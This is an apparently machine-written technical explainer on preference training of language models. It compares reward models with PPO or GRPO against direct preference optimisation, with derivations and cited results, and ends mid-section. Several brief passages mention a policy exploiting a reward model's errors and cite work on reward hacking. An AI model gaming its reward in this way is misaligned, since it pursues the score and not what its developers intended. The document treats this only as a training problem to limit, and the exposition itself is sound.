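# Reward models and direct preference optimisation: two ways to train on the same judge's labels

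## Preference judges, their labels and the two ways to train on them

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. A judge compares two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one. The judge may be a person, a panel of people or another language model. The developer then uses many thousands of these labels to make the model more likely to write the kind of response the judge prefers.

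The developer must also decide how to train on the labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate network, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Any judge can supply labels for either method, but labels that suit one method can work badly with the other, so the choice of judge and the choice of method interact in practice.

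### The model before preference training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and training shifts probability from some responses to others.

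A newly pretrained model continues text in the style of its training data, which often doesn't help someone who has asked a question. Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce demonstrations of good responses to a set of prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

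Before preference training starts, the developer sets aside a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. This is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual measure of how far the policy has since moved from it is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The expectation is taken over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would seldom give. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to the average. A coefficient called beta sets the strength of the penalty, so a high beta keeps the policy close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two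 reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. DPO has no explicit penalty term, but its loss contains the same reference model and beta.

### How a judge produces a label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. GPT-4's answer was chosen. Zuma had left office in 2018, so accuracy was probably the reason, but GPT-4's answer is also longer and more cautious, and the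 pair doesn't record which quality determined the choice.

Human judges often label more than two responses at a time. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a fair share of the labels would have been different if another contractor had given them. Other projects ask for a win, a loss or a tie, or for a rating of how much better one response is. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* how developers convert answers in any of these formats into trios of prompt, chosen response and rejected response.

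A language model can also label preferences from written instructions. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the judge receives a task description, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the text with two numbered candidates. The researchers take the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one. They run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the candidates because position affects the judge's choice, and average the results. The output is a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4, which rounds to an ordinary preference pair.

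Scoring is the main alternative to pairwise choice, and the best-known example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of GPT-4's judgements. The researchers collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers gave it a written standard for each score, showed it all four responses at once so that it would grade them consistently, and required a rationale with every score.

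Three students compared 400 pairs, partly from UltraFeedback and partly from benchmark test sets, to test how closely GPT-4's judgements match human ones. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, since ties counted as a third answer. The students agreed with each other slightly less often, between 55% and 58% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 could stand in for one student about as well as another student could, although 400 pairs and three annotators are a small sample.

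Scores become pairs by comparison. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Hugging Face's chat model of the same name, averaged each response's scores on the four criteria, marked the response with the highest mean as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. It used a random pick instead of the lowest-scoring response to get more varied and more difficult pairs. If the four means are 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 1.5, the rejected response could be nearly as good as the chosen one (4.5) or a failure (1.5), and the record would have exactly the same form.

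### Why either method can use either judge's labels

The standard loss functions of both methods use the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response from the dataset. The reward-model loss falls as the reward model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one. The DPO loss falls as the policy, measured against the reference model, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Neither loss uses the judge's identity, instructions or reasons, so a developer could replace every human label in a file with GPT-4's and run the same training code.

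Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on soft labels, which record the judge's probabilities instead of only its choice. A soft label of 0.6 could also come from a panel of ten people who split six to four. Soft labels work for both reward models and direct preference optimisation because both losses are forms of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which works with fractional targets as well as with 0 or 1.

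Researchers have used UltraFeedback for both methods. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, on it, partly mixed with human-labelled datasets, and then optimised a 13-billion-parameter chat model against UltraRM with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Tunstall and colleagues used the same GPT-4 scores to train Zephyr with DPO. Cui's team counts 340,025 pairs in the dataset, while Tunstall's team kept one pair per prompt, or roughly 64,000. This difference came from how the teams chose to prepare the data and was not required by either loss.

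### The Bradley-Terry model and what it discards

A label gives only an order, whereas training needs quantities. Both methods bridge the gap with a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

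$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Adding five points to every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score. The derivation of DPO depends on this fact. The score comes from the reward model in RLHF and from the policy's own probabilities in DPO, so DPO inherits the assumptions behind the formula, as Liu and colleagues note.

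GPT-4 wrote a rationale for each UltraFeedback score, but neither the reward model loss nor the DPO loss uses any of it. In the pair about South Africa's president, the preferred answer is both true and longer, so the label fits the rules "prefer true answers" and "prefer longer answers" equally well. Only pairs in which the true answer is shorter can distinguish the two rules.

A single label doesn't record how strongly the judge preferred one response to the other. In the invented scores above, a win by a quarter of a point and a win by more than three points produce the same label. Repeated comparisons recover some of this information. If judges prefer one response to another nine times in ten, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log 9, or about 2.2. When a dataset contains each comparison only once, as Zephyr's does, training can estimate the gap only from similar pairs.

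No set of scores can represent cyclic preferences. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A panel can produce such a cycle even when each member is consistent. If three people rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit then gives all three responses the same score. A judge who grades or ranks a whole set at once cannot create a cycle within it, because the grades or ranks already form an order. Cycles come from separate pairwise choices and from pooling the labels of several judges.

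Even without cycles, a real judge's preferences may not fit the formula. Under the formula, odds multiply, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C exactly 90% of the time (3 × 3 = 9 to 1).

Pooling also hides disagreement between annotators. Liu and colleagues observe that the basic model treats all annotators as having the same preferences. If half strongly want brief answers and half strongly want thorough ones, the fitted scores come out equal, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

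### The four combinations in practice

With two kinds of judge and two methods there are four combinations, and developers have built real systems in each.

In InstructGPT, the standard example of combining human labels with a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on contractors' rankings and then optimised the policy against it with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues also used human comparisons but trained with DPO instead, testing it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

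Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, kept the reward model but used an AI to judge harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model write two responses to a prompt designed to elicit harmful behaviour, then asked a second model, in a multiple-choice question, which response better satisfied a given principle. They drew the principle for each comparison at random from a list of 16, one of which favours the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge's probabilities for options (A) and (B) became the label, and these soft labels worked much better than rounded ones when the judge answered without first reasoning in writing. Bai and colleagues describe the rest of the pipeline as "exactly the same as RLHF". The training data combined 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human-labelled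 comparisons for helpfulness.

Zephyr used AI labels instead of human ones and DPO instead of RLHF. Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on machine-written dialogues and then ran DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs with beta at 0.1. Training required no human annotation, and runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 6.86 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained by RLHF on human feedback. Part of that lead may reflect GPT-4's own preferences, because GPT-4 grades MT-Bench and had also labelled Zephyr's training data. The result is good evidence that AI labels work with DPO, but it is poor evidence about which method or judge is better, since the two systems also started from different base models.

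| | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judge** | InstructGPT: Ouyang and colleagues used contractors' rankings | Summarisation and dialogue models: Rafailov and colleagues used human comparisons |
| **AI judge** | Constitutional AI: Bai and colleagues used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness | Zephyr: Tunstall and colleagues used pairs made from GPT-4's scores |

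Lee and colleagues compared judges more cleanly by running the same reward-model pipeline twice, once with human labels and once with labels from Google's PaLM 2. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the human-labelled policy to the supervised baseline 73% of the time and the AI-labelled policy 71% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two policies tied when compared directly. On harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-labelled policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled policy.

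### What the names RLAIF and DPO refer to

Bai and colleagues called their procedure "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. The name has caused some confusion because it combines a training method (reinforcement learning) with a source of labels (an AI), and writers differ over which they mean. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, treat RLAIF as keeping the full reinforcement learning procedure and present DPO as a later simplification, so a reader could easily conclude that the two are rival algorithms. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) instead identifies the source of the feedback as the key difference between RLHF and RLAIF. Liu and colleagues use the term more broadly still, to include using AI labels either to train a reward model or to optimise the policy directly. In that broad sense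 Zephyr is an instance of RLAIF, though its training involved no reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also work without a trained reward model, so the lack of one does not identify DPO either. Lee and colleagues also tested a variant called direct RLAIF, in which a language model rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training and the rating serves as the reward. This variant does not use preference pairs.

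DPO does not require AI labels. Rafailov's team derived it for human preferences, and the association with AI labels probably comes from open models such as Zephyr, whose developers combined an inexpensive AI judge with an inexpensive training method. Tunstall and colleagues marked the label source separately from the method, writing "dDPO" for DPO on a stronger model's labels and "dPPO" for reinforcement learning on such labels, where "d" means "distilled".

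## Training a reward model on the labels and optimising against it

RLHF uses the judge's labels only to train the reward model, which then takes the judge's place during reinforcement learning.

### Training the reward model

A reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Its last layer turns an internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token. The developer replaces this layer with a linear head, a set of weights that turns the representation at the last token of the response into one number. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, the head starts with random weights and the rest of the network keeps its pretrained weights. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters against reward models of 6 billion,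 partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

Write $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r_\phi$ for the reward model with parameters $\phi$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the judge's choice, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

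If both responses in a pair score the same, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points and rises to 3.05 when it trails by three. The strength of the correction equals the probability that the reward model gives to the rejected response, which is about 5% with the three-point lead and 95% with the three-point deficit. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. It never quite stops on the others, because a wider gap always lowers the loss slightly, and this can lead to overfitting. Developers usually go through the data only once, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

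Ouyang's team found that the reward model overfitted within a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs together. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. They fixed the overfitting by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same update, which also let the model process each response only once.

As with any Bradley-Terry scores, only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, and the 2019 paper rescaled its scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Both adjustments apply equally to every prompt, so they don't remove the offsets between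 prompts.

Some developers have tried to train on how strongly the annotator preferred a response, which a plain label doesn't record. Lambert describes how Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin inside the loss, so that the chosen response's score had to exceed the rejected one's by more when the annotator had marked it as much better. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

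### What a trained reward model makes possible

The main benefit of a reward model is that it can score new responses without further labelling. Ouyang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. People could not have kept up because, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) points out, they would have to give fresh feedback before every update. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass over the pool would need more than nine million scores. A language-model judge could supply them, but each score would require another call to the judge.

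The developer can also test a reward model before using it to train another model. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks as the judge did. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained on the labels from four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the contractors left out and 72.4% on those in the training groups. The reward model had therefore learned mostly shared preferences, and it predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

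A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Because scores are numbers, developers can also average the scores of several reward models or add rules of their own. Lambert describes a common rule for responses cut off by a length limit. A reward model can score truncated text unpredictably, so developers give these responses a fixed penalty and use the reward model only on finished ones.

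### Optimising the policy against the scores

Each round of the second stage has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy for a batch of prompts.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model.
4. Update the policy so that responses with a high net score become more probable and those with a low one less so.

Over many rounds this approximately maximises

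$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The second term, averaged over responses, is beta times the KL divergence. Suppose beta is 0.05. A response with a score of 2.0 and a log ratio of 10 (the policy now makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the reference model does) is worth 1.5 after the penalty. A response with a score of 1.8 and a log ratio of 2 is worth 1.7, so it ranks higher under the objective despite its lower score. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. For their final models, Ouyang and colleagues added another term that continued training on ordinary pretraining text, to reverse drops in performance on standard language benchmarks.

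The update cannot differentiate the score with respect to the sampled words, because words are discrete. Policy-gradient methods get round this by adjusting the probabilities of the tokens that the policy actually produced:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and the gradient is the direction of change in them that makes the response more probable. $A$ is the advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected. Suppose every response to a prompt scored between 7 and 9. Raising each one in proportion to its raw score would push up good and bad responses alike, and it would take a very large sample to tell which should be raised more. Subtracting a baseline of 8 gives the better responses a positive advantage and the worse ones a negative advantage. A baseline that depends only on the prompt greatly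 reduces the sampling noise in the updates without changing their average.

### PPO's value network and GRPO's group average

PPO and GRPO differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. PPO trains a second network to provide it, the value network (also called the critic), which predicts the final net reward from a partly written response. For the question about South Africa's president, it might predict 1.0 at the start of the answer and 0.2 once the policy has produced "Jacob Zuma". The drop of 0.8 is attributed to those two words rather than to the whole answer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* explains that in practice PPO takes a weighted average of two kinds of estimate. Estimates based on the value network's next few predictions have little noise but inherit its errors, while estimates based on the actual final reward avoid those errors but are noisy.

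PPO also limits the size of each update. The developer often takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, so the policy drifts away from the version that generated them. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under that earlier version. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)\big]$$

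where clip keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage whose probability was 0.10 gets no further push from this batch once it passes 0.12. This limit applies to movement since the last batch, whereas the KL penalty applies to movement since the start of training.

PPO thus needs to hold four networks in memory and train two of them at once. The value network is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes when explaining why DeepSeek chose GRPO to train a large general-purpose model on preferences.

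| Network | Role | Weights during this stage | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the responses | Trained | PPO and GRPO |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | PPO and GRPO |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | Usually frozen | PPO and GRPO |
| Value network | Predicts the reward from an unfinished response | Trained | PPO only |

GRPO replaces the value network with an average. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

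$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and every token in a response receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the group average suits reward models trained on comparisons. Subtracting the average cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which a value network would have to learn for every prompt. GRPO is simpler, but it needs more samples per prompt. It also assigns credit less precisely, because it lowers the probability of a good sentence in a poor response along with the rest.

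### Where training becomes unstable

The most basic problem is noise in the gradient. Each update relies on a limited sample of responses, and a few lucky or unlucky ones can determine its direction. Lambert notes that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse, as in tasks where most responses score zero.

The right value of beta depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score without changing beta has the same effect on the best policy as halving beta, so a value that works with one reward model can constrain the policy too little or too much with another. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tried values between 0.01 and 0.05. Lowering beta from 0.05 to 0.0325 helped runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not runs with smaller ones. The 2019 paper has an option to adjust beta during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, but most current systems keep beta fixed,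 according to Lambert.

PPO's value network adds errors of its own. It must make a prediction at every token, but the reward model scores only the complete response. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as a reason for not using a value network. A common precaution is to initialise the value network from the reward model's weights, as both Ouyang's team and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* did.

In an ablation of remedies, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) added three changes, one after another, to a basic PPO with a batch size of 64. The first was advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The second was a larger batch, which averages out more noise. The third was to update the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy's weights, so that the penalty does not hold a rapidly improving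 policy close to its starting point.

| Training | Dialogue: reward score | APPS, introductory problems | APPS, competition problems | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

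APPS and CodeContest are sets of programming problems, and the percentages are the shares solved within five attempts on APPS and within 1,000 on CodeContest. On these tasks, basic PPO left the model worse than before reinforcement learning, while the full recipe more than doubled its success on the hardest APPS problems. On dialogue, basic PPO had already achieved most of the gain, and the three changes together added only 0.012. Dialogue was also the only task in the table with a learned reward model. The programming tasks used automatic tests, with a reward of 10 for passing them all and 0 otherwise, and such sparse rewards make gradients noisy. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence about reinforcement learning on all-or-nothing rewards than about training on a judge's preferences. Because Xu and colleagues added the changes cumulatively, the table doesn't show what each would have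 achieved alone.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even a stable run may make little progress if the reward model's scores are too close together, because the gradient depends on the differences between them. Suppose a reward model gives the policy's four most likely responses scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. The order may be perfect, which is all that accuracy measures, but the advantages are so small that the policy hardly changes.

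Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big]$$

When the reward model's scores for the initial policy's responses to a prompt have low variance, the objective is nearly flat around that policy, and any given improvement, in the reward model's scores or in true quality, takes a long time. A lower bound on that time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. There is also a proof, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training against one that gets almost every comparison wrong. The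 inaccurate model in the proof scores one very good response far above all others, and the policy quickly moves to that response.

Their experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and prompts from UltraFeedback. An existing high-quality reward model served as the true reward, so the researchers could easily measure real improvement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs and made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. With all the rewards on a common scale, the squeezed model had an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.111, while the five trained models had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses and variances of 0.314 to 0.630. Yet the squeezed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Over the first couple of epochs, optimising against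 a trained reward model could even raise the true reward more than optimising it directly.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but slow to train against, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because optimising against an inaccurate reward model eventually pushes the policy towards the wrong responses. In a second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

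Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates one policy's typical responses clearly may give nearly equal scores to everything another policy produces, and Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model changed from one policy to the next. A benchmark that ranks reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of responses does not measure this. The ranking is more informative for best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order of the scores matters. Averaging several reward models may help with reinforcement learning, since it is less likely that all of them give nearly equal scores to the same responses. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO, even though its division by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps between rewards and so ought to help.

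### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on reinforcement learning for language models concerns verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code, without a judge. The methods from this work are now also used in preference training, but most of the evidence for them comes from tasks without a learned reward model.

GRPO and its relatives have become common alternatives to PPO. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses score alike. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Dr. GRPO with only one step per batch is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, with the group average as its baseline. Two other variants, GSPO and CISPO, change the clipping because a single token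 with an extreme probability ratio can dominate an update in long responses, and because clipping can stop the model from learning from rare but important tokens.

Some developers now omit the KL penalty, including the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo. This saves the memory needed for the reference model and makes sense when the reward comes from a reliable test. A learned reward model is accurate only near its training data, so the original reason for the penalty still applies to preference training. Training without a value network can still be unstable. In *R³L* (2026), standard GRPO on a simulated household task stalled at a reward of about 0.4, and its KL divergence from the reference model passed 10 after step 200.

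Generation and training now often run at the same time on separate machines, so the policy learns from responses that a slightly older version produced. The two sets of machines may also compute different probabilities for the same token from identical weights, because they run different software. Lambert describes the standard correction, truncated importance sampling, which reweights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities and caps the weight. How stale the responses can be is still an open question, but training seems to tolerate more staleness than developers assumed. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, divided training into as few as four large rounds of generation and optimisation. Their method, which loosened the clipping and blocked the most destabilising negative updates, matched or beat standard GRPO on mathematics in about half the time.

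Some researchers now defend PPO's value network because it can assign credit within very long responses. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) traced much of PPO's instability to two faults in how developers train it. One is that developers often discard responses that hit the length limit, treating them as noise. If the value network is never trained on these responses, it learns the expected reward of finished responses only, and the policy then has no incentive to finish. In one coding run, the reward on finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. The remedy is to discard unfinished responses when updating the policy but keep them when updating the value network.

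The other fault is that prompts with erratic rewards dominate the value network's updates. The expected squared gradient for a prompt is proportional to the squared prediction error plus the variance of the reward, so noise makes up a growing share of it as predictions improve. Zhou and colleagues weighted each prompt by the inverse of its rewards' standard deviation and split each batch into four for the value network, so that an outlier would distort fewer updates. Their best scores were higher than ordinary PPO's by a relative 15% on coding, 2% on mathematics and 9% on search tasks, with one run per method and task. Ordinary PPO was unstable even with batches of at least 512 responses, eight times Xu's baseline.

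## Training the policy on the labels directly

Under RLHF's KL-penalised objective, every reward function has exactly one best policy. A developer can therefore work backwards from a policy to a reward function for which that policy would be best. DPO fits this reward function to the judge's labels, which trains the policy.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the objective that RLHF maximises in its second stage, the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. Their derivation allows any reward function $r$. For a single prompt $x$, dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, because $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$:

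$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the values in the denominator summed to one over all responses. They don't, but dividing them by their total makes them a proper distribution. The total is

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

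The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If one response's reward is a point higher than another's, this multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

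Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but they could not use it directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens each. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The unknown term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

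$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigg( \beta \bigg[ \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \bigg] \bigg)$$

The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. Every response then has an implicit reward, which comes from the policy's own probabilities:

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

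Looking for the parameters that make the judge's labels most probable gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. DPO therefore trains a reward model, but the network being trained is already the best policy for that reward, so no further optimisation is needed to find it.

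Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward in this form rules out no reward functions that matter. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same comparisons and have the same best policy, and every such family has exactly one member that a policy can express as an implicit reward. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which is not true of real networks, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

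### What a training step does

For one preference pair, gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \beta\, \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is a weight, equal to the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong answer. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. As with a reward model, a three-point lead reduces the weight to 5%. With beta at 0.1, this lead requires a gap of 30 between the two log ratios, or 0.1 per token if the whole gap comes from one response of 300 tokens. When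 Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

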